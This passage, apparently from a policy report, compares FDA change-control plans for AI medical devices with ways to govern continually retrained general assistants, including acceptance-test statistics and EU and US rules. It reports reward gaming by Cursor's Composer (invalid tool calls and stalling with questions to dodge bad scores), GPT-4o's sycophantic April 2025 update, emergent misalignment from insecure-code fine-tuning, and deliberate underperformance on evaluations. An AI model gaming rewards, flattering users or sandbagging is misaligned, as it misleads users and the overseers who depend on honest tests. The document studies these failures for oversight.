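In its other examples, the FDA holds makers just as strictly to what the plan lists. The maker of the feeding-tube program needs a new application when it uses the same X-rays to train a model that detects a collapsed lung, even though the new function is as accurate as the original. The maker of an ultrasound program for shoulders needs one just to advertise better performance in a subset of the children the device already serves. The maker of a program that recommends ventilator settings needs one even for a change listed in the plan, because it had to use a different reference standard from the one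 in its protocol.

When a device's maker next applies to the FDA for something outside its plan, it summarizes the changes it has already released under the plan. The FDA does not intend to review those changes again, but it needs to know how the current device performs. If the agency clears a new 510(k) for the changed device, other companies can use that version as the predecessor for their own products. Until then, they must compare their products with the version before any changes.

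### Automatic and local changes

In all six of the FDA's worked examples, the manufacturer develops and tests a change before releasing it, and no device updates itself. The FDA says it will consider plans for automatic changes, but that they add complexity. It suggests makers set clear limits on automatic updates and recommends discussing them with the agency before applying. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*, a 2026 review, cautions that an authorized plan is "not blanket permission for autonomous learning".

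A self-updating monitor would have to carry out much of the protocol on its own. It would need fresh test cases, a way to compare each new version with the original, and a way to reject versions that failed. The reference standard would probably be the hardest part to automate. If clinicians have to review every test case, the device can update only as fast as they work. If software supplies the answers instead, its mistakes could make a bad update look like a good one. The FDA asks makers whether they plan to automate any part of this step, but does not recommend a method.

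The maker must also specify in the plan whether a change is global, affecting every copy of the device, or local, affecting only some. A local change might suit a particular hospital or even an individual patient. The maker describes the conditions that would justify such a change, and the labeling has to reflect the version at each site.

The ventilator program is an example of a local change that works as planned. At first, its maker does not have enough data on patients with a particular condition. The maker later retrains the model on new data from these patients, checks the results against their outcomes and any adverse events, and installs the new version only at the sites where it applies. The maker does not need to submit a new application because the plan covered all of this.

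Local changes are the closest device equivalent to giving each customer of an AI product its own weights. They are harder to test than global ones because there are fewer cases to test each version on. A small hospital may see too few patients with a rare condition to show that its version is better than the original, or even no worse. Pooling data from several hospitals would give a more reliable result, but only for the hospitals' average patient.

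### Uptake and results

Few makers have used change plans so far. Of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025, only 43 (5.4%) had a plan. The first of these plans dates from the third quarter of 2023. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports these figures from a research letter by Patryk Dabek and colleagues in *JAMA Health Forum*.

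Dabek and colleagues also checked which elements of each plan were public. A list of modifications was public for 90% of the plans, a modification protocol for 83%, a plan for notifying users for 74% and an impact assessment for 72%. All four elements were public for 72% of the plans. The other plans may still be complete, because the FDA lets makers leave trade secrets and confidential commercial information out of public summaries. But a hospital that relied on those summaries could not always find out how its device might change, or how the maker would decide that a change was safe.

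Among devices with a notification plan, 70% used updated labeling or instructions, 33% used messages in the device's interface and 30% used direct correspondence. Eglovitch reports that the researchers see the low uptake as a possible missed opportunity to improve devices and attribute it to barriers nobody has yet identified. Some possible barriers appear in *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), a document from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, through which national regulators coordinate their rules. A plan makes the first application more complex, and only some of the countries where a company sells may accept it. Uptake may also have been low because the FDA did not issue final guidance until December 2024, and some makers may not expect to make changes large enough to need a plan.

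There is even less evidence on what happens after an update. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, report on a device whose developer updated it under a plan. Fibresolve analyzes chest CT scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorized the first version in 2024. The second version adds a new type of model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If any of this information is missing, the software uses the first version instead.

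The developer ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The first version identified 34 of the 83 and the second identified 37. Among the other 217 patients, false positives fell from 29 to 26. The two versions disagreed about ten patients, and these totals imply that the second was right about eight of them and the first about two. The improvement was too small to rule out chance. But the plan required only that the second version be no more than ten percentage points worse than the first, and it met that standard for both sensitivity and specificity (the share of patients without the disease whom the software correctly clears).

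The Fibresolve study shows that a developer can substantially update a device under a plan, in this case with a new model design and new inputs. It is weaker evidence that the update helps patients. The developer ran the study itself and tested the update on the same patients it had used to test the first version. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that this was not a new external validation. They trained the second version on separate patients, which reduces the risk that it had learned the test cases, but the results can't show how it performs in hospitals today.

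No published study appears to have followed devices in clinical use after their makers updated them under a plan. Plans may well bring improvements to patients sooner, because the maker does not have to wait for a new review, but nobody has compared the speed or safety of these updates with that of updates that went through a separate application.

### Advance permission outside the United States

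In 2023, the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency jointly published five guiding principles for change plans in devices that use machine learning. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that the principles call for, among other things, changes that are clearly defined and verifiable. The principles do not themselves give a maker permission to change a device.

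IMDRF cites the joint principles in its own document, which also sets out five principles. A plan should be focused and bounded, based on risk, supported by evidence, transparent to users and regulators, and useful throughout the product's life. It should contain the same three parts as an FDA plan, although IMDRF calls the protocol a "change plan". The document is not binding, and it covers a narrower range of products than section 515C. It applies only to software, while the FDA could accept plans for many other changes to devices and how companies manufacture them, as Al-Faruque (2026) notes in *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*. IMDRF notes that some countries may let a maker revise minor parts of a plan without new authorization.

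The European Union's AI Act allows advance permission for AI systems it classes as high-risk, which include many medical devices but also systems used outside medicine, such as in recruitment. Before selling one, the provider has to complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". It exempts changes to systems that continue to learn after release if the provider determined those changes at the time of the first assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation.

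This exception serves much the same purpose as section 515C, but the Act gives providers less guidance. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how much detail providers need to give about future changes. A provider can't tell from the text alone whether a broad description, such as monthly retraining on user data, would be enough. The Act's concept of a substantial modification also has no direct equivalent in the EU's separate regulation on medical devices, so a device maker may have to assess the same update under two different standards.

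## Writing a change plan for a model with no fixed purpose

A device maker can write a change plan because it knows what the device is for. Suppose the developer of a general coding and office assistant wants the same kind of advance permission to retrain its model every week on what users accept, reject and correct. People use the assistant to write programs, draft letters, build spreadsheets and carry out short tasks with their email and calendars. There is no official format for a change plan for this kind of assistant, so the developer borrows the FDA's and lists each change with a limit and a test.

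### A draft with four entries

| Planned change | Limit | Test before release |
|---|---|---|
| New programming libraries | Only languages the assistant already supports; at most a set loss on older coding tests | Write code for unseen tasks and run it against automatic checks |
| Fewer needless refusals | Refusals of harmful requests stay within a set margin of the original version | Answer two fixed collections of requests, one harmless and one harmful |
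| A company's house style | One customer's copy; wording and layout only | The customer's editors compare old and new drafts without knowing which is which |
| Fewer confirmation questions | The assistant still asks before it sends, deletes or pays for anything | Complete simulated office tasks |

The first entry is closest to device practice. A program either passes its checks or fails them, so the reference standard is clear and easy to apply. The developer can't name the libraries in advance, but it can describe the kind of data it will add, much as a device maker can plan to retrain on more scans of the same type. However, some new libraries are tools for probing computer networks, and an assistant that learns to use them well will pass the test but may also get better at breaking into networks.

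For the second entry, let h be the share of harmful requests that the assistant refuses and z the non-inferiority margin. The developer may release the new version if it refuses fewer harmless requests and

h(new) > h(original) − z.

The FDA's rule for its patient monitor has the same form, but clinicians can find out afterwards whether a patient was unstable. It is often harder to find out whether a refusal was needless, because the answer depends on who was asking. A hospital's engineer and an extortionist could send identically worded questions about a flaw in the hospital's software.

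An average can also hide a serious loss. Suppose the harmful collection contains 1,000 requests, 50 for each of 20 kinds of harm. A margin of two percentage points would let the new version answer 19 more of them, and all 19 could concern the same kind of harm. The developer could set a separate margin for each kind, but only for the 20 kinds it had thought of.

The third entry assumes that a model's style can change without changing its content. If a bank's letters never admit fault, an assistant trained on them may learn to leave the bank's mistakes out of an internal incident report too. Even a rule only about length can affect the quality of the work, as Anthropic found with its 25-word limit.

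The last entry becomes risky when the developer combines it with the second, because an assistant that refuses less and asks less will carry out more borderline requests before anyone double-checks them. The developer could add a test for that combination, as a device maker would, but it would then have to test every other pair of entries in every kind of work the assistant does.

### Where the draft fails

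The FDA expects a device maker to test performance that a change was not meant to affect. There are only a few such things to test in a program that finds misplaced feeding tubes, but a general AI assistant would have to be tested on everything else people use it for, and nobody has a list of those uses.

The European Commission ran into this difficulty when it had to explain which models count as "general-purpose" under the AI Act. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) say that a precise list of the capabilities and tasks involved is not feasible. The Commission instead looks mainly at training compute, the amount of calculation used to train the model. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, or single arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, or images or video from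 text. These criteria are a workable way to decide which models the law covers, but they do not help a developer decide what to retest after an update.

Unlisted uses matter to a change plan because a change made for one use can affect others. Betley and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they trained the existing model further, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied insecure code without telling the user. They then asked the model eight selected questions unrelated to code. It gave harmful or malicious answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. When the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a class, the effect disappeared, even though the code was the same.

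Those examples were bad on purpose, and the researchers chose questions that revealed the effect. A responsible developer would also try to filter such code from its training data. But users often accept insecure code without noticing, and the assistant in the draft plan learns from what they accept. If the entry for programming libraries included only coding tests, the developer could miss this kind of change.

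The draft's third weakness concerns unplanned abilities. In the FDA's example, the retrained monitor could also predict instability, but until its maker obtains a new authorization, the device on the ward only sounds an alarm when instability begins. A doctor can use a device for an unauthorized purpose, but a nurse cannot get a forecast from this one by typing in a question.

The assistant, by contrast, accepts any request. If a weekly update makes it better at interpreting blood tests or finding flaws in software, every user has the new ability at once, even if the developer has not advertised it or does not know about it. The developer could use a filter to block some requests, which would be roughly equivalent to leaving a use unauthorized, but it can only write a filter for an ability it knows about.

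Draft guidance that the European Commission published on May 19, 2026 is meant to stop developers from avoiding responsibility by keeping a product's purpose vague. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's summary, if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not exclude high-risk uses, those uses would count as part of its intended purpose, making the system high-risk. This would cover an all-purpose assistant that employers could use to rank job candidates. The provider could avoid this by excluding such uses in its documentation, which would change the system's legal status but not what it can do. The EU has also postponed the high-risk rules for uses such as recruitment until December 2, 2027.

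### Limits on results

A developer that can't list its changes could promise certain results instead. It would be free to retrain on whatever it liked, as long as each new version stayed within agreed limits. Write cₖ for the model's score on dangerous capability k and sⱼ for its score on safety behavior j. The developer may release a version only if

cₖ ≤ Cₖ for every k, and sⱼ ≥ Fⱼ for every j,

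where each Cₖ is a ceiling and each Fⱼ a floor. It might also have to show that the new version is no more than a distance D from the version that evaluators tested. These limits replace the list of permitted changes as the change envelope.

To set the ceilings, the developer first needs a list of dangers, which is much shorter than a list of uses. The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is a good place to start. It names four risks that every signatory must assess for its most advanced models: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The score for cyberattacks might be the share of practice systems that the model breaks into.

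The score depends on how hard the testers try. Samwald and colleagues therefore commit signatories to draw out a model's full ability, for example by giving it better tools, more computing time or extra training. Signatories must put in at least as much effort as the people who might misuse the model, and must reduce the risk that it deliberately underperforms. This is feasible before a major release but would be very hard to repeat every week.

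A ceiling can also block improvements the developer wants. Much of the skill needed to repair software is also useful for attacking it, so the draft's first entry would tend to raise the cyber score. Eventually the developer would have to stop improving the assistant's coding, persuade the regulator to raise the ceiling, or argue that its safeguards make the extra capability safe. Under the last option, safety would depend mostly on the floors.

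The developer could measure a floor by sending the model harmful requests, some of them disguised, and counting refusals. For actions, the developer could run simulated office tasks and count how often the model deletes a file without asking. A floor is easy to explain and compare across versions. As with the test for needless refusals, though, the result holds only for the kinds of request in the collection.

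#### Distance from the evaluated version

A limit on distance seems to avoid this problem, since the developer would not have to know in advance what might go wrong. The simplest measure is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two sets of weights. For old weights w and new weights w′, that is

‖w′ − w‖ = √Σ(w′ᵢ − wᵢ)².

A model with only two weights shows why the distance the weights move is a poor measure of how much behavior changes. The model multiplies its input x by a and then by b, so its output is abx. If a and b are both 1, the output equals the input. If a then changes to 10 and b to 0.1, the weights move a distance of about 9, but the output stays the same for every input. If instead a stays at 1 and b falls to 0.9, the weights move only 0.1, about one-ninetieth as far, but every output shrinks by 10%.

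Large networks have the same property on a much bigger scale. Swapping two units in a layer, together with all their connections, changes many weights without changing any answers, but a small shift in the right weights could make the model comply with many requests it had narrowly refused. A limit on weight distance could still serve as a rough alarm for unexpectedly large updates, but it could not show that a small update was safe.

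The alternative is to measure the distance between the answers. Write p₀(y | x) for the probability that the evaluated version gives answer y to request x, and pₜ(y | x) for the same probability in the current version. A standard measure, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

D(x) = Σ p₀(y | x) log [p₀(y | x) / pₜ(y | x)],

where the sum runs over all possible answers. It is zero if the two versions have identical probabilities and grows as they diverge. The developer can estimate it by sampling answers from the old version, comparing the probabilities that both versions assign to them, and averaging over many requests.

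This at least measures behavior, but it doesn't measure how much each change matters. A new house style would produce a large average distance because it changes almost every answer slightly. If one request in 100,000 sought help with a weapon and the assistant stopped refusing them, the average would barely move. The developer could give dangerous requests extra weight, but it would then be choosing in advance which behavior matters, as it does when it sets a floor.

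#### A limit already in use

The code of practice already contains one limit of this kind. A signatory can reduce some of its duties if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on lightweight benchmarks relevant to the risk, within a negligible margin of error, though the signatory may disregard a minor increase that does not materially raise the risk. The signatory must also foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and know of no difference in design, behavior or safeguards that is likely to increase the risk materially.

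The code guards well against gradual drift by requiring that a reference model either was on the market before the code was published or has had its own full risk assessment. A developer therefore can't compare each week's version with the previous week's and let small differences add up. The FDA's monitor example has the same safeguard.

Limits on results suit a general model better than a list of planned changes, at least for the gravest harms, because the developer can measure a dangerous capability without knowing which update produced it. The limits offer less protection against ordinary failures, since an assistant could stay within all of them while its advice on tenancy law got steadily worse.

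### When a changed model counts as new

Lawmakers have already set rules for when a changed model needs fresh assessment or disclosure. A good way to compare these rules is to ask whether an assistant that gets only small weekly updates would ever trigger them.

#### The European Union

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a general-purpose model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, the main run that gives it its general abilities. Anything the provider later does to develop the model, before or after release, belongs to the same lifecycle, so these updates would never make it a new model. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary, confirms that such development includes fine-tuning by the original provider. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, but it bases its enforcement on them.

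A separate test applies when another company modifies the model. That company normally becomes the provider of the modified model, with duties limited to the modification, if

compute used for the modification > ⅓ × compute used to train the original.

If the company can't learn or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of a fixed threshold. The threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk, the law's most advanced class, and 10²³ FLOP for other models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers will become providers "only in exceptional circumstances".

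Suppose a company retrains someone else's model every week, using 0.1% of the original compute each time. Each update is far below the one-third threshold. If the company had to add up the compute from every update, it would pass the threshold in week 334, after more than six years. The test refers to "the modification", which does not clearly require adding updates together.

Compute is also a poor measure of how much a model's behavior has changed. Training on the 6,000 examples in Betley and colleagues' experiment would have needed only a tiny fraction of the compute used to train GPT-4o. The Commission accepts that compute is an imperfect proxy for a model's abilities, and chose it partly because companies can estimate it fairly easily.

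The EU also requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce those risks throughout a model's lifecycle. The code of practice by Samwald and colleagues describes one way to do so. Under the code, signatories run lighter evaluations at trigger points, which they can define by time, training compute or users' access, among other things. They also prepare a model report for the EU's AI Office that explains why the model's risks are acceptable. They must update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" this explanation, such as a material change in the model's capabilities after further training or access to new tools.

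If the signatory made the change deliberately, it must finish the new report and a full risk assessment before releasing the change. If the change does not count as deliberate, the signatory only has to update the report within a reasonable time after becoming aware of the problem. It is unclear which rule would apply to a model that updates itself, since the developer decides to let it learn but does not choose what it learns.

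Small weekly updates might never be material one at a time. But the code also requires a signatory to send an updated report at least every six months for each of its most capable models if the model's capabilities, tendencies, or access to tools and other resources have changed since the last report. The change does not have to be material, so the weekly assistant would trigger this rule if it was among its developer's most capable models. There are exceptions if a more capable model is less than a month away, or if the current one qualifies as similarly safe or safer for every risk.

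Six months is still a long time for a model that changes quickly. At Cursor's pace of one checkpoint every five hours, a developer could release about 876 versions between reports. A cheaper model with many users might also fall outside the rule because it isn't among its developer's most capable models.

The model report contains something like the first part of an FDA change plan. The signatory describes in general terms how it intends to develop the model over the next six months, and how future versions may differ in capabilities and tendencies. This gives officials some warning, but the signatory doesn't have to specify pass marks for the changes, and the AI Office doesn't authorize the changes in advance.

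#### California and New York

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the first of two similar state laws on frontier models. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report includes the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use, but these do not limit later training the way a device's authorized use limits its maker. SB 53 does not define "substantially modified", but it requires a developer with annual revenue above $500 million to explain in its published safety framework how it decides when a modification is substantial enough to require a new report.

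Small updates may never trigger this duty if the developer chooses to compare each version only with the one before, but the differences will eventually add up if it compares each version with the one in its last report. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but do not have to publish a framework explaining how they decide.

SB 53 does add up computing power, but it uses the total to decide which models count as frontier models. A model counts if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning by its developer. A long series of updates could therefore bring a smaller model under the law. After that, further compute doesn't change the model's status.

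The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same phrase and also leaves the test to large developers. It requires them to describe "in detail" how they handle the question, while California requires them only to describe their approach. The governor signed the final amendments on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

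#### The companies' own triggers

Both states rely on developers' frameworks, so the rules companies write for themselves matter a great deal. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organization GovAI.

Anthropic's October 2024 version had an unusually clear rule for gradual change. The company would carry out a comprehensive assessment if a model was "notably more capable" than the last one assessed that way. A model met this standard if either its effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) had increased fourfold or six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. The second test would eventually trigger an assessment of the assistant updated weekly, however small its updates were.

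Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from February, moved to regular risk reports, which Anthropic planned to publish every three to six months. Version 3.4, dated July 8, still has rules on the scope, timing and external review of these reports. Anthropic can also change the policy's thresholds. In April, it clarified its definition of the point at which AI greatly speeds up AI research, after readers found the wording unclear. Anthropic said this did not significantly change the policy's substance. Still, a developer that can reword its own threshold has more freedom than a device maker, which generally needs the FDA's approval to revise a change plan.

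The other two leading companies have used different triggers. In its first framework, published in May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to re-evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The three-month trigger would catch steady change, much like Anthropic's six-month rule. OpenAI's April 2025 framework covered new frontier models, significant changes in how it deployed an existing model, and incremental updates that brought an unexpectedly large gain in capability. A series of small, expected gains would not clearly meet any of those conditions.

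If a rule requires reassessment only after a single large or "substantial" change, a model can change a little every week without triggering it. Reassessment on a fixed schedule will detect the accumulated change, as long as the developer compares the current model with the last one it fully assessed.

### Generative AI in medical devices

Device regulators have so far faced only a mild form of the problem of generality. The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, held its first meeting in November 2024 and spent two days on how to oversee generative AI devices from design through use. It returned to the subject in November 2025, focusing on mental health. It first discussed a hypothetical prescription chatbot that provides therapy to adults with major depression, then considered variations, including sale without a prescription and use by children.

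A general chatbot may already talk with people in all of those groups. Each extension of the hypothetical device raises its own questions about evidence and risk. For example, someone who buys the device without a prescription may never have seen a clinician, so nobody may have checked whether they have depression or some other condition.

The committee only advises the FDA, and neither meeting led to the authorization of a generative device. The agency's list still included none after its September 2026 update. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compares six arrangements for governing AI and rates the FDA's system "strong" on accountability. But he notes that most authorized devices are narrow programs whose performance reviewers can still assess, and suggests that generative devices may test the system's limits. These are one analyst's ratings, but they fit the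 FDA's record.

### Narrow products built on a general model

A good reply to much of this section is that a regulator can authorize a narrow product built on a general model without authorizing the model for every use. For example, the maker of a program that uses a large language model to draft hospital discharge letters can state an intended use, accept only patient records as input, block unrelated requests and have clinicians check drafts against the records. The maker can also write a reasonable change plan, with entries for a new record format or a new type of ward, without listing everything the underlying model can do.

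The EU's AI Act already makes a similar division. If one company supplies a general-purpose model and another builds it into a product, the first has duties for the model and the second for the finished system. The model's provider generally has to keep documentation up to date so that companies building on the model understand its abilities and limits.

This approach works best when the product is narrow. In *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems*, a survey of more than 300 studies, Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels of autonomy in medical AI agents. At the lowest, a program suggests findings or drafts a report, and a clinician confirms each decision. At the highest, it would manage a whole process, from checking scan quality to diagnosis, reporting and follow-up appointments. They find no current system that fully reaches the highest level, and describe agents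 that improve through their own clinical experience as an aspiration. A maker could write a change plan for the lowest level today. A product at the highest level would do so many connected tasks that its plan would start to run into the same difficulties as the assistant's.

Even a narrow product depends on a model that its maker may not control. If the supplier retrains the model, the discharge letters may change even though the maker has done nothing. The maker can insist on a frozen version, but only while the supplier keeps it available. Moving to a successor would replace the most important part of the product, and a change plan would need a protocol for that, written in advance.

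Authorizing products also leaves the general model unexamined. Its ability to help with a cyberattack does not depend on the discharge-letter program, so a regulator that reviewed only the program would have no reason to test for it. The regulator would also have no reason to test the general assistant, which people can ask about their symptoms whether or not its developer offers it for medical use. Ceilings and floors would have to apply to the underlying model, and the developer would have to test each update against them before release.

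## Testing each update before release

Ceilings and floors are useful only if the developer checks each new version against them. Device makers already do this with the acceptance test in the modification protocol. A developer can run the same test on a general model but needs far more data, especially if the model changes several times a day. Cursor's coding model and a 2025 update to ChatGPT show what can go wrong when a developer relies on users' reactions.

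### How the acceptance test works

One entry in the draft change plan for a general assistant was for reducing needless refusals without making the assistant answer dangerous requests more often. As with a device, the developer sets aside a collection of dangerous requests that the training team can't use. It also fixes the pass mark, the number of requests and the statistical method before it has a new version to test.

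Suppose the original version refuses 99.0% of dangerous requests and the non-inferiority margin is 0.1 percentage points. The new version may then give at most one more dangerous answer per 1,000 requests. The developer tests only a sample of all possible requests, so it also has to allow for luck. Write r(new) and r(old) for the measured refusal rates, d for the margin and SE for the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in the difference between the two rates. The new version passes if

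r(new) − r(old) − 1.96 × SE > −d.

The factor 1.96 gives a one-sided error of 2.5%, so a version whose true refusal rate is exactly 0.1 points lower has a 2.5% chance of passing.

This rule puts the burden of proof on the developer. Even a good version will probably fail if the sample is small, because the standard error will be large, so the developer has a reason to use a larger sample. If the developer instead looked for a statistically significant decline, it would have a reason to use a smaller sample, which would be less likely to reveal one.

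### Why the comparison version matters

If the developer compares each version only with the one before, every update can lower the refusal rate by the full margin of 0.1 points. After fifty such drops, the rate has fallen from 99.0% to 94.0%, and the model gives 60 dangerous answers per 1,000 requests instead of 10. If the developer compares every version with the original, the rule permits no rate below 98.9%, or 11 dangerous answers per 1,000, however many updates there are.

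The fall to 94.0% is a worst case. An update that truly lost the whole margin would usually fail the test, but updates with smaller losses would pass more often. With a sample just large enough to give an equally safe version an 80% chance of passing, an update that lost half the margin would pass about 29% of the time. Fifty such updates that passed would still lower the rate to 96.5%.

Comparing only with the original, however, can miss the loss of earlier improvements. Suppose early updates raise the refusal rate to 99.8%, and a later one drops it back to the original 99.0%. Dangerous answers rise fivefold, from 2 to 10 per 1,000, but the model would probably pass because it is no worse than the original. A comparison with the previous version would catch the drop. This is a good reason for the FDA's recommendation that makers compare each modified device with both the original and the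 last modified version.

### How many requests the test needs

The FDA asks makers how they will determine the sample size, but does not prescribe a number. A standard approximation for the number of requests to give each version is

n = (z_a + z_b)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²,

where p is the expected refusal rate. For a one-sided error of 2.5%, z_a is 1.96. For 80% power, z_b is 0.84; this gives a version exactly as safe as the original an 80% chance of passing. With p = 0.99 and d = 0.001, n is about 155,000.

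The intensive care monitor needs much less data. With a sensitivity of 90% and a margin of two points, the same formula gives about 3,500 episodes of instability per version. The difference comes mainly from the margin, because halving it quadruples the sample. A developer could accept a margin of 0.5 points and test only about 6,200 requests, but the rule would then allow 15 dangerous answers per 1,000 instead of 11. Applying the 0.1-point margin separately to each of 20 kinds of harm would take about 3.1 million requests.

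Paired tests need fewer requests because an updated model will often fail on the same requests as the original. In a paired test, the developer gives both versions the same requests and looks at the ones on which they differ. The share of requests on which they differ, q, replaces 2p(1 − p) in the formula. If q is only 0.4%, the developer needs about 31,000 requests.

Comparing each update with the original model protects against gradual decline, but it tends to require more test requests the longer the model keeps learning. After many updates, the current version may fail on quite different requests from the original, even if its overall refusal rate is the same. If the failures became completely unrelated, q would rise to 1.98% and the paired test would need as many requests as the ordinary one.

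### Cursor's five-hour cycle

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor retrains its Composer coding model on users' responses. RL, or reinforcement learning, makes a model more likely to do things that earn a numerical reward. Software in the users' editors records how they respond to the current checkpoint. Cursor collects billions of tokens, or fragments of text, from these interactions and turns the responses into rewards. It then adjusts all the model's weights, runs the new checkpoint through a set of tests and releases it if there are no significant regressions.

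The whole cycle takes about five hours. Speed helps the training itself, because this method works best on data from the version it is adjusting. Older data makes training harder and more likely to push a behavior past the point where it helps.

Cursor checked the results for Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, in which different users get different versions. Code edits that stayed in the user's project rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. These are useful gains for a coding tool, although Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error. The measures are weak evidence of safety, because a user who gets the dangerous answer they wanted has no reason to send a dissatisfied follow-up.

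#### How the model gamed its reward

Training on these rewards also taught Composer two ways to avoid bad scores without doing better work. The first involved tool calls, the commands a model issues to read a file or run a program. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid calls, so Composer learned to issue an invalid call on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept the failure from counting against it. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as bad results.

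The second was harder to recognize. Composer's reward depended partly on the edits it made, with no penalty for code it did not write. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Such questions are often a good idea, but the reward never gave Composer a reason to stop asking and start editing. Without a change, the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward. A safety test that only checked whether the assistant asked before acting would have missed the problem, because Composer was asking more.

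In an earlier Cursor product, a similar incentive was intentional. Tab suggests code as the user types, and Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate its training with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and zero for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

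so the model does best by staying silent when p is below 25%. The real reward was more complicated, but the new model made 21% fewer suggestions and users accepted 28% more of those it made. Together, these figures imply that the total number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1%. Most of the benefit was fewer interruptions, which was what Cursor wanted. For Composer, holding back was a fault.

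Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes this kind of gaming riskier but also easier to catch, because real users trying to finish their work are harder to satisfy than a simulated test. This is plausible for a coding tool that stops editing code, but less convincing for a security flaw the user never notices or for behavior that users like.

#### The acceptance test at this speed

A five-hour cycle allows at most 1,752 updates a year. If Cursor ran the refusal test described above on each one, and every update were exactly at the margin, the test would wrongly pass about 44. If every update were exactly as safe as the original, it would wrongly reject about 350. Real updates would vary in safety, but a small error rate matters more when a developer runs the test this often.

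The developer can make the test stricter to compensate. To keep the chance of even one wrong pass in a year at 2.5% or less, it could divide that 2.5% equally among the 1,752 tests. Each test would then need about 500,000 requests per version, a little over three times as many as before. That is a lot of requests, but the narrow margin adds many more of them than the number of updates does.

Jackson and colleagues are concerned that a checkpoint might be worse than the previous one, but they don't describe an acceptance test of this kind, mention a fixed original version, or define a significant regression. If Cursor compared each checkpoint only with its predecessor, small losses could accumulate without any single update failing.

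#### Whether Cursor still works this way

It is unclear whether Cursor still updates its model every five hours. AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026) reports that SpaceX acquired the company in August 2026 and renamed the product on November 30. Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026) records that Cursor removed Composer 1.5, the model in the A/B test, from its documentation by July 8.

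In early December, Cursor's product page, *Composer*, listed Composer 2.5 as the current model. The page still linked to the article by Jackson and colleagues, with a summary about releasing improved checkpoints "multiple times a day", but had no information on whether Composer 2.5 follows that schedule. The company is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceX's AI division. The article is therefore good evidence that a developer can update a model every five hours, but not that Cursor still does so.

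### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a more serious problem with user feedback. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the problem, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

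OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fuller account of the review before release. OpenAI ran the new version on test questions about mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. It also ran safety tests, which could block a release but mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Experienced staff talked with the model to see whether anything seemed wrong. Finally, a small number of users received the new version in an A/B test.

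OpenAI's update to GPT-4o generally did well on the test questions, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt "slightly off". They did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its release tests measured it. The company released the update despite the testers' subjective doubts because users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call".

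OpenAI's update changed how the model used feedback, memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial separately. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early explanation was that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so the ratings probably made the problem worse.

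By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. The next day, it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

#### What the acceptance test would have changed

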